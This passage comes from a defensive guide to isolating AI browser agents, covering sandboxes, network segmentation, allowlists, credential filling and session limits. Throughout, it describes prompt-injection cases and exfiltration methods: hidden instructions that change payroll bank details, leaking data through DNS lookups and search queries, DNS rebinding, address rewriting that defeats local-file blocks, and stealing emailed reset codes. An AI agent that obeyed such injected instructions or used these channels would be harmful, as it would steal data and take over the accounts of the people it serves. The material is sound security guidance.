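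The second layer, Chromium's sandbox, is also worth checking because it sometimes fails to start inside a container, and a common workaround is to disable it. OpenAI's sample code explicitly enables it.

A container is probably enough for an agent that visits a few sites the organisation trusts. For an agent that reads the open web, the extra kernel is worth the additional memory and start-up time. OpenAI makes a similar distinction. Its container recipe has no outside network access, and for internet tasks OpenAI advises a virtual machine or an environment restricted to the sites the task needs.

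### Automation ports

The software around an agent usually controls a Chromium browser through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, which Google built for debugging. A program that uses the protocol can list the open tabs, read pages, run code in them and copy cookies. When a browser offers the protocol on a network port, it requires no password, so any program that can connect has as much control as the agent's own software, and an attacker who connects this way doesn't have to fool the model.

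Developers normally restrict such ports to loopback (localhost), which blocks other machines but not other programs or users on the same machine. OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers, applies this restriction to the control service that drives its agent-only browser profile. In OpenAI's example of a containerised desktop, the page for watching the desktop listens only on loopback and has no password. OpenAI warns that other local users can open the page, and therefore tells developers to run the example on a trusted machine with a single user.

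OpenClaw can also attach to the user's real, signed-in Chrome through the same family of debugging tools. Changing one setting therefore moves the agent from the second row of the table to the first, and an administrator who approved the product because it used a separate profile might never notice the change.

Hosted browsers expose the control connection to the internet and protect it with a secret token instead of limiting it to loopback. An example in the documentation for CoderClaw, another agent tool, puts the token in the hosted browser's web address. Web addresses end up in log files and error reports, so anyone handling such an address should treat all of it as a password.

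Attackers can also reach the agent through other extensions in the same profile. Travis Media's *Claude for Chrome* (2026) describes a flaw, reported by Manifold Security in May 2026, in which another extension could forge clicks to start Claude tasks such as reading the user's Gmail. It was still unpatched in mid-July. The forged tasks triggered a confirmation screen if the user had left approvals on. The flaw is a good reason to follow OpenAI's advice that developers disable extensions in an agent's browser where they can.

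Where the software allows it, a private pipe is better than a port for controlling the browser, because only the program that started the browser can use the pipe. If a port is unavoidable, it should require authentication and be inside a virtual machine that runs nothing else of value. The agent's browser should also be unable to open the port's address. Zenity's researchers attacked other local programs through localhost, and a hijacked agent might attack its own control port the same way.

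### Moving files in and out

People who run an agent in a virtual machine soon want to move files, such as spreadsheets and reports, in and out of it. Each route they open for files weakens the isolation, and uploads are the easiest route to use for stealing data.

According to Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a guide for developers whose software lets Claude operate a browser, file upload is off by default. Claude writes the path of the file to upload while reading untrusted pages, so a malicious page could steer it towards any file the software can read. Anthropic tells developers who enable uploads to accept files only from one dedicated folder, which should hold only what the task needs. The software must work out where a path leads before checking it, because a path such as uploads/../payroll/salaries.csv begins in the permitted folder but ends outside it. A symbolic link, a file that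 points to another file, can also lead outside the folder and is harder to spot.

The upload folder needs to be separate from the download folder, because otherwise any file the browser downloads becomes available for upload. An agent that downloaded a bank statement could later upload it to a hostile page.

Anthropic also tells developers to allow only http and https addresses. This is more reliable than just blocking local file addresses, as Perplexity did in Comet. Zenity's researchers got around that block twice.

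Downloads do most of their harm after they leave the agent's machine, when a person opens one on an ordinary laptop. They should be saved to a folder inside the container or virtual machine, where software can reject file types the task doesn't need, such as installers, and scan the rest for malware before anyone moves them out. Novita AI's *Why Browser and Computer-Use Agents Need a Sandbox* proposes much the same rules, though the company sells sandboxes. A malware scan will not catch injected instructions, such as text in a PDF meant for the next AI model that reads it.

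A download's URL can be sensitive, as can the file itself. Anthropic warns that after redirects the URL often contains a signed credential, and that developers should remove any part they don't want the model to see.

The safest way to share folders with a container is to provide one read-only folder with copies of the task's inputs and a separate folder for its results. OpenAI tells developers never to give a container their personal files, credentials or the Docker socket, which programs use to send commands to Docker. A hijacked program that can reach the socket can start another container with access to the host's entire disk. Developers often mount the socket for convenience without realising how much access it gives.

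### Cleaning up after a task

Deleting cookies leaves behind the data that sites keep in local storage, caches and service workers, which are scripts that a site installs in the browser to run in the background. Deleting the entire profile, container or virtual machine is easier and more reliable than clearing each of these separately, and it also removes anything an attacker planted for the next task.

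Clean-up commands can leave files behind, so the result is worth checking. In OpenAI's basic container recipe, the files inside disappear when the container stops, but screenshots that the developer saved on the host remain. The command that ends its desktop example removes the desktop, the viewer and their networks, but leaves files in the working directory. For hosted browsers, OpenAI advises setting a session timeout, closing the session even when the run fails, and checking the provider's dashboard if the clean-up fails. Sessions tend to get lost when runs fail, because a script that crashes before it closes the browser leaves it open, and the browser may then stay signed in on a remote machine that nobody is watching.

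Some data and access remain after the browser is destroyed. The screenshots and page text sent to the model's developer are subject to that company's retention rules, and any access the agent approved on another site stays in force until someone revokes it. A site may also keep accepting a stolen cookie after the browser is gone, so the software should log out before it destroys the browser.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft advise

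All three companies tell business customers and developers to keep these agents off ordinary workstations. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide to letting Claude operate a whole desktop, first recommends using a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges. It then advises against giving the model sensitive data such as login details, and suggests limiting internet access to a list of permitted domains and having a person confirm consequential decisions. Anthropic also trains Claude to resist prompt injections and scans what the tools return for them, but says the precautions are still important.

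OpenAI generally advises running the agent in an isolated browser or virtual machine, with a fresh browser profile and a list of permitted sites and actions. Its container recipe is for local experiments on a trusted host. It says a service deployed for other people should run on isolated hosts or virtual machines, authenticate each session and audit clean-up. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* adds that users who must not share data need separate environments.

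Microsoft recommends running agents built with Copilot Studio on dedicated, isolated machines, using an account with only the permissions the work requires. It also recommends setting a list of trusted websites and keeping only essential desktop applications on the machines. But by default, an agent runs with its maker's credentials, and Microsoft warns that anyone using a shared agent can then act with the maker's access on that machine.

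A customer could follow the advice about dedicated machines and still put the agent in a production session, as Microsoft's hosting options show. Microsoft's *Configure where computer use runs* lists three options: a hosted browser, a pool of cloud PCs or the customer's own machine. The hosted browser is the most isolated, since it isn't joined to the customer's directory and can't reach company resources, but Microsoft doesn't recommend it for production and may throttle it when demand is high. The customer manages the cloud PCs, which can reach Microsoft 365 and SharePoint. They also have single sign-on through the Windows login, according to Microsoft's *Use Cloud PC pool*, so an agent may arrive at a company site already signed in.

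The same companies take fewer precautions in their consumer products. Claude for Chrome uses whatever accounts the user is already logged in to. Anthropic now offers an alternative in Cowork, its assistant for office tasks, which has a browser that doesn't touch the user's tabs or logins, according to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*. eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Its Own Browser for Web Tasks* describes this browser as suited to repetitive work that needs few accounts, and says it was released two weeks after OpenAI shut down its Atlas browser. Someone who only wants an agent to compare prices has little reason to use the Chrome extension instead.

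### A contained browser that is signed in

Many of the tasks people want done require an account, and vendors are building isolated machines for such tasks. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Expands Researcher Agent with Secure Computer Use* (Kirkpatrick, 2025) describes an agent that works in a hosted Windows virtual machine and can log in to sites and use the data behind the login. The virtual machine protects the user's computer from the agent, but it doesn't protect the site, which receives valid requests from a signed-in user.

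Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* makes the same point about how the browser keeps each site's cookies separate. Steel, which sells hosted browser sessions, also concedes that isolating a session does not settle whether the agent should follow an instruction it finds on a page.

Suppose a payroll clerk's agent runs in a fully patched virtual machine with no shared folders or open ports, and the clerk logs the agent in to the live payroll system. An employee's uploaded form contains a hidden instruction to change the sales team's bank details for that month, and the agent saves the new account number in each record. Nothing has escaped from the virtual machine, and destroying it will not restore the old account numbers.

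## Keeping the agent off the corporate network

The payroll attack needed a signed-in session, but many internal systems don't require one because they accept requests from any machine on the company network. A hijacked agent on an office workstation can use these systems even from a browser with no cookies.

### What a workstation can reach by position

Internal sites such as wikis, staff directories, build servers and test copies of live systems often have no login, or only a shared password that someone has posted on the wiki.

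Routers, printers and cameras usually have a settings page on the local network. MDN's *Local network access*, a reference page for web developers, describes a common attack in which a malicious site gets a visitor's browser to change the router's settings for the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.com into numerical addresses. The attacker can then send everyone behind that router to fake sites. Many people never change the default password, which makes the attack easier. A hijacked agent can also read the settings page, look up the default password for that model and log in.

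The workstation also runs programs of its own on localhost, which Zenity's researchers attacked in several products.

On most public clouds, a virtual machine can request information about itself from a metadata service at 169.254.169.254, and the response can include temporary credentials for the company's cloud account. An ordinary office laptop has no such service, so moving an agent from a laptop to a cloud machine can add the risk of exposing these credentials while removing other risks. Providers now commonly require requests to include a special header that a plain page visit doesn't send, but an agent that can run code, or a program that has broken out of the browser, may be able to add it.

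Some outside services also check where a connection comes from. A supplier's portal might accept logins only from the company's public internet address, and an agent whose traffic leaves through the office connection passes that check.

### A new profile and automatic sign-in

Shapira and colleagues describe a separate local browser that starts without the user's cookies. Its requests still leave from the same machine with the same network address, so a new profile removes none of the access that comes from the machine's place on the network. On a company's Windows machine, the browser may not stay signed out, because the operating system can sign it in.

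Integrated authentication is the older way to sign users in automatically. Chromium's *HTTP authentication* explains that when an internal server requires a login, Chrome can send the credentials that the machine stored when the user logged in, without prompting for a password. Chrome does this only for servers on a permitted list. If the administrator hasn't set a list, Chrome on Windows uses the system's Local Intranet zone, which by default excludes any name with a dot in it, so http://payroll would qualify but http://payroll.example.com would not. An administrator who lists the company's whole domain extends automatic sign-in to every server under it.

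Microsoft's cloud accounts have a newer form of automatic sign-in. Microsoft's *What is a Primary Refresh Token?* describes a token that signs users in to websites when Windows adds it to the browser's requests. Edge supports this natively, and Chrome can do it through an extension. Chrome also has a built-in option that does the same for Microsoft's login pages, according to text/plain's blog post *Browser SSO / Automatic Signin* (2023). Both Chrome methods can also report the device's state, which some companies use to admit only managed, fully patched PCs. A hijacked agent on such a PC would pass this check, while an attacker's own computer would be blocked.

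Chrome has turned off integrated authentication by default in Incognito and Guest sessions since version 81, and Okta, which sells single sign-on, reports that Edge does the same. The built-in option for Microsoft accounts doesn't work in those modes either. A new profile doesn't get this protection, because its sessions are regular ones. Microsoft's *Enable Ambient Authentication for InPrivate and Guest profiles* describes the Edge policy that controls this, which can limit automatic sign-in to regular sessions. Administrators can also use the policy to allow automatic sign-in in private windows, so a company's setting is worth checking.

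| Where the browser runs | Systems that trust its network address | Automatic sign-in as the user |
|---|---|---|
| New profile on the workstation | Same as the workstation | Yes, wherever the company has set it up |
| Incognito or Guest window | Same as the workstation | Off by default |
| Separate local account on the workstation | Same as the workstation | Usually not, unless somebody adds the user's work account |
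| Virtual machine on the workstation | Usually the same, through the workstation's connection | Not unless somebody logs in to it with company credentials |
| Host outside the network, with no VPN | Only those that trust that host's address | Not unless somebody logs in to it with company credentials |

### Chrome's Local Network Access permission

Chrome has a defence that seems designed for this problem. Since version 142, public websites have needed the user's permission to send requests to private addresses or localhost. According to Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026), Chrome 145 split this into separate permissions for the local network and localhost, and Chrome 147 extended the requirement to WebSocket and WebTransport, two ways for a page to keep a connection open. The requirement makes it much harder for a page's script to attack a router while a person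 or an agent is reading the page.

Chrome's Local Network Access prompt doesn't restrain an agent that opens the router's page itself. In *Intent to Ship*, the thread that announced the feature, Thompson (2025) confirmed that users can still go directly to a router's settings without a prompt. In February 2026, a notice about a later extension of the feature, also titled *Intent to Ship* (Chromestatus, 2026), stated that Chrome still enforced no such restrictions on main-frame navigations. A main-frame navigation loads a page as the whole content of a tab, as when an agent enters an address or follows a link. The exemption is sensible for people, who would otherwise see a prompt each time they opened the company wiki. *Local Network Access*, a draft specification from the web standards group WICG, raises the possibility of covering these navigations later.

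Chrome also doesn't yet check requests from one internal site to another. According to Google's release notes, a request from an intranet site to localhost needs permission, but Hubert Chao, an engineer who works on the feature, wrote in the February thread that Chrome wasn't enforcing that case.

Many companies run a proxy, a server that fetches pages on a browser's behalf, on a private address. WICG notes that Chromium treats a page fetched through such a proxy as if it came from the proxy's address. A hostile public page then counts as local and can send requests to other local addresses without a prompt. Administrators can use a policy added in Chrome 146 to mark the proxy's address as public, which should restore the prompt for local addresses that the browser contacts directly.

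The check can also have bugs. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5881 chromium-browser* (2026) records a medium-severity flaw, reported in April, that bypassed it. The check is still worth keeping on, and administrators can deny the permission in advance so that an agent controlling the desktop has no prompt to click. But only a control on the network can stop the agent from opening internal pages.

### Building the separation

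NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* describes a design in which the user's laptop serves only as a display and the agent works in a managed virtual machine elsewhere. NVIDIA sells products for such systems and gives no test results, but most of the network controls it describes are standard, and any organisation can set them up. For a browser agent, these controls involve five steps.

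1. Put the agent's machine on its own network segment, meaning a part of the network with a firewall between it and everything else, or on a host outside the company. Give it a public address that no supplier's portal trusts. If the machine is in a cloud that connects to the office, turn off the automatic sharing of routes between the two, as NVIDIA advises for Microsoft's Azure, so that the machine never learns a path into the corporate network.
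2. Install no VPN on it. A VPN would put the machine back on the corporate network, whatever its physical location. A virtual machine on a laptop can usually also use the laptop's VPN, which is one reason a laptop is a poor place for it.
3. Block private addresses in both versions of the internet protocol, IPv4 and IPv6. The firewall that does this has to be outside the agent's machine, because an attacker who takes over the machine could switch off a firewall running on it.
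4. Send name lookups through a resolver that the organisation controls. A resolver is the server that answers DNS queries. This one should know no internal names, and the firewall should block lookups sent to any other.
5. Send web traffic through a proxy with an outbound allowlist, and have the firewall drop every other outgoing connection. Without the firewall rule, the proxy is only a browser setting, and a program that has escaped from the browser can ignore it. WebRTC, which browsers use for video calls, can also bypass a web proxy.

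If the proxy and the resolver have private addresses, the firewall needs exceptions for those two machines on the ports they use.

The third step needs a complete list of address ranges. WICG's draft includes one for browsers, and most of it works equally well for a firewall. The notation 10.0.0.0/8 means every address that begins with 10.

| Address range | What uses it |
|---|---|
| 10.0.0.0/8, 172.16.0.0/12, 192.168.0.0/16 | Private IPv4 networks |
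| 100.64.0.0/10 | Internet providers' internal networks, and some VPNs |
| 169.254.0.0/16 | Devices on the same link, and cloud metadata services |
| fc00::/7 | Private IPv6 networks |
| fe80::/10 | Devices on the same link, in IPv6 |
| 127.0.0.0/8, 0.0.0.0/8, ::1 and :: | The machine itself |
| ::ffff:0:0/96 | IPv4 addresses written in IPv6 form |

The list does not cover every company's internal addresses. WICG notes that most addresses on an IPv6 intranet count as public under its rules, because IPv6 has enough addresses for an organisation to give each internal server a globally unique one. Some older companies and universities do the same with IPv4. An organisation that uses public addresses internally therefore has to add its own address blocks to the list. If it blocks only the IPv4 ranges and leaves IPv6 on, an agent may be able to reach the same internal servers over IPv6.

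A network firewall can't enforce the row for the machine itself, because traffic to localhost never leaves the machine. The remedy is to run nothing else of value on that machine.

### Checking the address after the lookup

Rules that block by domain name can miss private addresses, because a domain's owner decides which address it resolves to. An attacker can register a harmless-looking domain and point it at a private address such as 10.0.0.5. A filter that checks the text of a link for private addresses lets it through, because the link contains only the domain name.

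DNS rebinding is a more elaborate version of this trick:

1. The agent opens the attacker's site at news.example. The lookup returns a public address, the filter approves it, and the page loads with the attacker's script.
2. The attacker has set the DNS answer to expire after a few seconds. When the script makes its next request, the browser looks up the name again, and this time the answer is 10.0.0.5.
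3. The browser connects to the internal server at that address but still regards it as news.example. If the scheme and port are unchanged, the script and the server's reply have the same origin, so the same-origin policy lets the script read the reply.

For this reason, WICG requires browsers to check the numerical address on every new connection. A proxy should do the same. It should look up the name, check the address, and connect to that address without a second lookup, because an attacker could change the answer between lookups. WICG also warns that a name with both public and private addresses may pass the check on one attempt and fail it on another. The simplest rule for a proxy is to refuse any name that has at least one private address.

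Checking the numeric IP address also catches addresses written in unusual ways. For example, browsers accept 2130706433 as 127.0.0.1, and ::ffff:10.0.0.5 is an IPv6 form of 10.0.0.5. Zenity's researchers first got past Perplexity's block on local files by rewriting an address in a similar way.

The address check matters most when the agent can open any public site. With a short allowlist, an attacker would first have to gain control of a permitted domain name, but the check is still worth having because it takes little effort.

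### Leaks through permitted sites

An allowlist stops an agent from sending data directly to an attacker's server, so attackers look for permitted sites that will relay it. Trail of Bits' auditors demonstrated several ways to relay data like this.

One attack used name lookups. The tested agents could open Wikipedia, so an injected instruction directed them to open an address such as leaked-data.wikipedia.org, with the stolen text in place of "leaked-data". No such site exists, but the browser still has to look up the name. If the lookup is unencrypted, anyone who can see it in transit can read the text. An attacker in another country normally can't see a company's DNS traffic, which limits who can use this method. But an attacker who controls the name servers for a permitted domain would see the lookup even if it was encrypted for the first part of the route.

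This leak is fairly easy to close. The allowlist should name exact hosts, such as en.wikipedia.org, instead of everything under wikipedia.org. The proxy and resolver should refuse any other name before looking it up. The order is to check the name, look it up, then check the address.

Leaks through search engines are harder to prevent. In another of the auditors' attacks, the agent searched Google for the stolen data together with words that almost nobody searches for. Google's Search Console shows website owners which searches led to their site appearing in the results, so an attacker whose site appears for those words can read the stolen data in the query. The agent has contacted only Google, and the traffic looks like an ordinary search.

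A hijacked agent can leak far more through sites that accept posts, messages or uploads than through read-only sites. If github.com is allowlisted so that the agent can read documentation, a hijacked agent may be able to post a customer list there publicly. Not giving the agent a GitHub account reduces this risk, but an injected instruction can sometimes log it in to the attacker's account, as in Trail of Bits' login-link attack, and the agent could then upload data to that account.

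A proxy has trouble telling these cases apart because encryption hides everything except the host name. It can detect that the agent is using a file-sharing service but not whose folder is open. Some proxies can decrypt traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again, which lets an administrator allow reading and forbid uploads. Such a proxy can also read every password that passes through it, which makes it a valuable target. The search trick still works when uploads are forbidden, because the stolen text is part of the address of an ordinary page request.

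An allowlist still reduces how much an attacker can take unnoticed. If each name lookup carries 100 characters, stealing a file of a million characters takes 10,000 lookups, which should stand out in the resolver's log, but a password fits in a single lookup. The organisation should therefore judge an allowlist by how well it protects the smallest piece of valuable data the agent can read.

### Narrow lists and open-ended research

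A narrow allowlist works well for a repetitive task. An agent that copies delivery dates from two suppliers' portals needs access to only those portals and the hosts that supply their scripts and login pages. An administrator can find those hosts by running the task once by hand and reading the proxy's log. The list will occasionally need updating when a portal changes, and it is acceptable to learn this from a failed task.

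Research tasks don't fit this approach, because someone who asks an agent to find every manufacturer of a certain valve can't say in advance which sites it should visit. If the administrator approves sites one at a time, the agent spends much of its time waiting, and people will probably start approving everything. Allowing whole categories of site, such as news or business, takes less work, but those categories include many pages where strangers can post.

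It makes more sense to let a research agent open any public site but give it no access to private data, which is one of Willison's three conditions for theft. The private-address blocks and the address check stay on, and the agent has no logged-in sessions, company files or memory of earlier tasks. A hijacked agent can then leak only its instructions and what it has read on public pages. Even that could be valuable to an attacker if, for example, the task is to research a company that the employer secretly plans to buy. A task like that should go to a person or to an agent restricted to a short list of sites.

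Some tasks, such as comparing competitors' prices with the company's own costs, need both the open web and confidential data. They can be split between two agents. One collects the public prices on a machine with open web access, and the other combines them with the costs on a machine that can reach only a few approved sites or none at all. The file passed between them should hold only what the second agent needs, ideally plain numbers in fixed columns, because free text could carry an injected instruction. This takes more effort than using a single agent, and if somebody makes the comparison only once a year, it is probably easier for that person to do the second half.

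### When the agent needs one internal application

An agent may need an internal system, such as the one for booking meeting rooms. Putting the agent's machine on the VPN is the quick solution, but on many company networks that would also let it reach the wiki, the build servers and the printers.

A better solution is to publish that one application through an authenticating gateway, a server that accepts connections from the agent's segment, requires a login, and passes requests only to the booking system. The agent's machine has no route to the internal network, so it can't contact anything else there even if an attacker controls it completely. The gateway can also limit which parts of the application the agent may open, and it logs every request under the agent's own account. That account should have only the permissions the task requires.

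Setting this up takes some care:

- The gateway should check the login on every request, including requests for files and for the application's programming interface. Otherwise an attacker can skip the front page.
- The gateway should forward only to a fixed internal address. If the requested link can influence the destination, the gateway turns into a general way into the network.
- Somebody should check whether the application fetches addresses on its users' behalf. Many do, to show a preview of a link or import a calendar. A hijacked agent could paste an internal address into such a field, and the application would fetch the page from inside the network and show it to the agent. The administrator should turn the feature off or restrict what it can fetch.

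The gateway doesn't protect the booking system itself. A hijacked agent can still cancel every meeting its account is allowed to cancel, and the blast radius includes everything the account can see in the application.

### Testing the isolation

In incidents at AI laboratories in 2026, test environments that their operators believed were isolated could reach real systems, so an organisation should test its own isolation instead of relying on the network diagram. The following tests take an administrator perhaps a day to prepare, and most can then run automatically. The administrator should run each one from the agent's browser and, where possible, from a command line on the same machine, because an attacker who escapes the browser won't be using its settings.

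1. Open an internal site by its name, then by its numerical address. Both attempts should fail.
2. Repeat the second attempt over IPv6, including any internal server that has a public IPv6 address.
3. Open the settings pages of a router and a printer.
4. On a cloud machine, request 169.254.169.254, with and without the provider's special header.
5. List the programs listening on localhost. There should be none that the agent doesn't need.
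6. Create a public name that points to a private address, add it to the allowlist temporarily, and open it. The proxy should refuse after the lookup.
7. Make the same name return a public address first and a private one a few seconds later, then load a page that makes a second request.
8. Connect directly to a test server on the internet without using the proxy, over both TCP and UDP, the two main ways to carry internet traffic.
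9. Look up a made-up name under a domain that the organisation owns but has not put on the allowlist, and check that the lookup never arrives at that domain's name server.
10. Follow a redirect from a permitted site to a forbidden one.
11. Visit the company's single sign-on page and an intranet site in a fresh profile. Neither should recognise the user.
12. Try to upload a harmless marked file to each permitted site that accepts uploads, then look for the attempt in the logs.
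13. From an office workstation and from the internet, try to connect to the agent's machine, including its automation port.

The first three tests should also be run from an ordinary workstation, where the connections ought to succeed. Otherwise, a connection that fails because a printer is switched off could be mistaken for one the firewall blocked. A new VPN client or cloud route can accidentally reconnect the agent's machine to the corporate network, so the tests should be repeated after each network change and on a regular schedule.

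## Keeping the agent out of production sessions

A machine that passes every network isolation test can still do serious harm if somebody signs its browser in to a live mailbox or payroll system. These systems may be on the public internet, where they accept the agent's cookie like any other user's and the firewall permits the connection. An organisation therefore also has to decide which accounts an agent may use, with what rights and for how long.

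### What an inherited session grants

Suppose an employee wants an agent to find a free hour for a meeting. The employee could give the agent narrow access through a token, a string that works like a password. The token would let its holder read one calendar until the evening. Many services issue such tokens through OAuth, a standard for giving software limited access to an account. An attacker who hijacks an agent with only this token learns when the employee is busy.

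A browser session doesn't limit an agent to the access its task needs. With the employee's cookie, a hijacked agent can read the calendar, cancel every meeting in it, share it with an outsider, and open the mail and documents in the same account. It can often also create access that outlasts the session, for example by adding a rule that forwards mail. Employees have these rights because they might need them some day, but a single task rarely needs more than a few.

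Two-factor authentication doesn't help once the session exists, because the site checked the password and the second factor before it issued the cookie. The technology site Notebookcheck notes that, with OpenAI's cloud browser, a stored cookie is enough to get into an account without either. Borah adds that an agent in the user's session causes no unusual login, so security software has nothing to flag.

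Single sign-on extends the problem to other sites. It lets employees log in once with an identity provider, such as Microsoft or Okta, and then open many applications without another password. If an agent opens the company's expenses site for the first time that day, the login usually goes like this:

1. The expenses site receives no session cookie of its own, so it redirects the browser to the identity provider.
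2. The browser attaches the provider's cookie from the morning's login. The provider sends the browser back with a signed statement of who the user is.
3. The expenses site checks the signature and starts a session.

The agent only has to open an address, without anyone typing anything. An estimate of the blast radius should therefore include every application the company has connected to the provider, even if the user has only one tab open. "Sign in with Google" buttons on outside sites work in much the same way.

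### Five levels of access

The table runs from the least access to the most.

| Arrangement | What a hijacked agent could still do | What becomes impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Logged-out browsing | Leak its instructions and what it has read, submit public forms, mislead the user | Anything behind a login |
| Test system with invented data | Damage the test system and misuse anything connected to it | Work on real records |
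| Separate agent account with a limited role | Read, change or send whatever the role allows | Tasks that need rights outside the role |
| Short login for one task | Anything the user can do on that site until the session ends | Tasks that run when nobody is there to log in |
| The user's own session | Anything the user can do on every site where the browser is signed in or can sign in automatically | Only what the product itself blocks |

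In the logged-out mode of ChatGPT Atlas, the agent used no existing cookies and could be logged in to an account only with the user's specific approval, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*. OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026 (*Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*), but any empty browser profile gives the same starting point. The profile stays logged out only if it has no saved passwords and the company's automatic sign-in is off. Logged-out browsing is enough for comparing prices, reading documentation and most public research.

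A test system suits software testing and pilots. AskUI's *What the agent may do*, a guide from a company that sells AI agents for testing software, recommends a separate test user for each suite of tests, with only the role the scenario needs and read-only access where the test only checks something. It advises against using a production account or a real person's account, partly because a failed run leaves screenshots of whatever the account could see. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* similarly advised companies trying out Atlas to use non-sensitive test data and avoid production credentials.

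Many test systems are less separate from production than they look. A test database copied from the live one contains real customer data, and a test system may still send real emails or connect to the live payment service. If the test system uses the company's single sign-on, a test user with a directory account may also have access to live applications. Once these connections are gone, the security team can plant prompt injections in the test records and watch what the agent does, which would be reckless on a live system.

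A separate agent account is usually the best choice for regular work on real data. For example, an employee can give the agent's account edit access to one calendar, so the agent can move a meeting without access to the employee's mail. In the payroll system, the agent's account could enter hours but not edit bank details, so the hidden instruction on the uploaded form would fail.

A read-only role prevents damage but not theft, because a hijacked agent can still copy everything it can read. For some tasks a write-only role works better. For example, an account that can submit expense claims but can't open earlier ones could be used to file false claims, which would be a nuisance, but it couldn't leak anyone's claims history.

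Setting up such accounts involves some traps:

- New accounts often join a group such as "all staff" automatically, and that group may be able to open half the company's shared documents.
- A single account for all the company's agents collects rights with every new task, so each task or team should have its own.
- The identity provider should let the account into only the applications it needs.
- Each account needs a named owner who will close it when the task ends. Many applications also charge for each account.

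With a short login, the user logs in to a site in the agent's browser and logs out when the task is finished. The agent has the user's full rights, but only on that site and for that task. Single sign-on can remove the one-site limit, because logging in through the identity provider also leaves the provider's cookie in the agent's browser, and that cookie can open other applications. The user can clear the provider's cookies after logging in and before the agent resumes, which normally leaves the application's own session intact. People forget to clear cookies, so it is more reliable for an administrator to have the provider block that browser from other applications, if the provider allows it.

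### Filling in a password the model never sees

If a user types a password into the chat, it becomes part of the conversation, and an injected instruction can get the agent to send it anywhere. A password manager can fill in the login form without the model's involvement. In July 2026, Cohen and Culea (2026), in *1Password for Claude*, announced such a system for Anthropic's Chrome extension on Macs. 1Password describes how it works:

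1. The agent reaches a login page and requests a login, with a short reason if it has one. 1Password treats the request as untrusted. It uses the request only to find matching logins and displays it as plain text.
2. The 1Password desktop app shows the user a prompt, and the user approves the suggested login, picks another or refuses.
3. The desktop app sends the approved login in encrypted form to 1Password's browser extension, which keeps it only in memory.
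4. Claude stops reading the page. The extension checks that the page matches a website saved with that login, fills in the form and submits it.
5. If the submission fails, the extension clears the form before Claude resumes.

The agent receives the login's title, the username and the saved websites, but not the password or one-time code. While the agent controls a tab, the extension removes its own buttons and suggestions from the page so the agent can't click them to fill in a login the user hasn't approved.

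The check in the fourth step protects against phishing. A perfect copy of the payroll site may fool the model and the user, but the copy has a different address, so the extension won't fill in the password. The strictest version compares the exact origin. A looser version that accepts any page under the same domain could give the password to an attacker who controls one subdomain.

Other vendors use variations on this approach. In ChatGPT's cloud browser, the user types the password into a secure form that sends it straight to the remote browser, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. A second model first looks for signs of phishing, and the user can inspect the address. These checks depend on the model's judgement and the user's attention, so they are probably easier to fool than a comparison of addresses. Gemini in Chrome can sign in through Google Password Manager with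 the user's permission, and the password isn't shared with Gemini, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. Users can withdraw the permission for each site.

Companies that run their own agents have further options. 1Password integrates with Browserbase, a hosted-browser provider. The user approves each time a credential is filled in from a desktop app, and the login happens on the remote machine. AskUI lets a test refer to a secret by name, substitutes the value only when the step runs, and removes it from reports and logs. A company can also run a proxy outside the agent's machine that adds the credential to requests for one permitted host. Even a program that escapes the browser then can't copy the credential, though it can still send requests through the proxy.

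All these methods stop an attacker from getting the password, which matters because people reuse passwords and rarely change them, but they do not limit what the agent can do once it has signed in. 1Password lists this among its accepted risks and leaves the agent's behaviour at that point to the agent product's safeguards. The payroll clerk's agent could have logged in this way and still changed the bank details.

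1Password's time limits also apply to the credential. Its extension discards the approved login when the task ends, when the browser closes, or after nine hours, whichever comes first, but the site's own cookie lasts as long as the site allows. An attacker may also be able to steal the session itself. Borah warns that one of the Claude extension's debugging tools reads network requests, which can expose OAuth tokens and session identifiers.

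### How a mailbox opens other accounts

Most sites verify account ownership by email before resetting a forgotten password. An agent that can read the user's mail can therefore take over many accounts it was never signed in to. It requests a reset, then follows the emailed link and sets a new password, or sends the emailed code to the attacker. Accounts on sites that email a login link instead of using a password take even less effort to access.

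Zenity's researchers used emailed codes in their attack on Claude for Chrome, and the vendors know about the problem. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, which covers a product the company has since withdrawn, gives the example of a user who lets the agent check their calendar and recent emails to find a restaurant for a group dinner. A malicious comment on a web page then directs the agent to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to the attacker's site. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) recounts a demonstration by the browser company Brave in which Comet was asked to summarise a page and fetched one-time passwords from the user's email.

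Read-only access to the mailbox is enough for this attack, since the agent only has to read the code. An agent that can also delete mail can remove the site's warning that the password has changed.

The safest arrangement is to give the agent its own mailbox and forward only the messages it needs, such as suppliers' invoices. Nobody should use that address to register for anything. If the agent has to work in a person's mailbox, a rule on the mail server can divert reset messages and codes to a mailbox the agent can't open, but the rule will miss some because sites word these messages differently.

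Changing how important accounts handle recovery gives better protection. An application that accepts only the company's single sign-on has no password of its own to reset. Passkeys, cryptographic keys stored on a person's device or in their password manager, remove the need for emailed codes at login. They don't help if the site still lets people recover an account by email, so an administrator should test the recovery process to see what it requires. Codes sent by text message can be as exposed as emailed ones, because many people can read their texts on a web page.

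### Session length and fresh logins

Applications commonly end a session after a period of inactivity, after a fixed total time, or both. An agent that keeps clicking never reaches the inactivity limit, so the fixed limit matters more. With a fixed limit of one hour, a browser left open on Friday is signed out by Monday, and a stolen cookie soon stops working. The limit does little against an attack during the task, because a hijacked agent can do a lot of damage in a minute.

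The identity provider's session needs a time limit too. If only the application's session expires, the application redirects the browser to the provider, which signs the user back in without requiring a password.

Fresh authentication requires a signed-in user to prove who they are again before a dangerous action, such as changing bank details. Borah recommends adding it to applications that agents use. OpenID Connect, a common standard for single sign-on, has a setting for this called max_age. For example, an application can require that the user logged in within the last 60 seconds, and the identity provider prompts for a new login if they didn't. The application also has to check the login time that the provider reports, because an attacker who controls the browser could remove max_age from the request.

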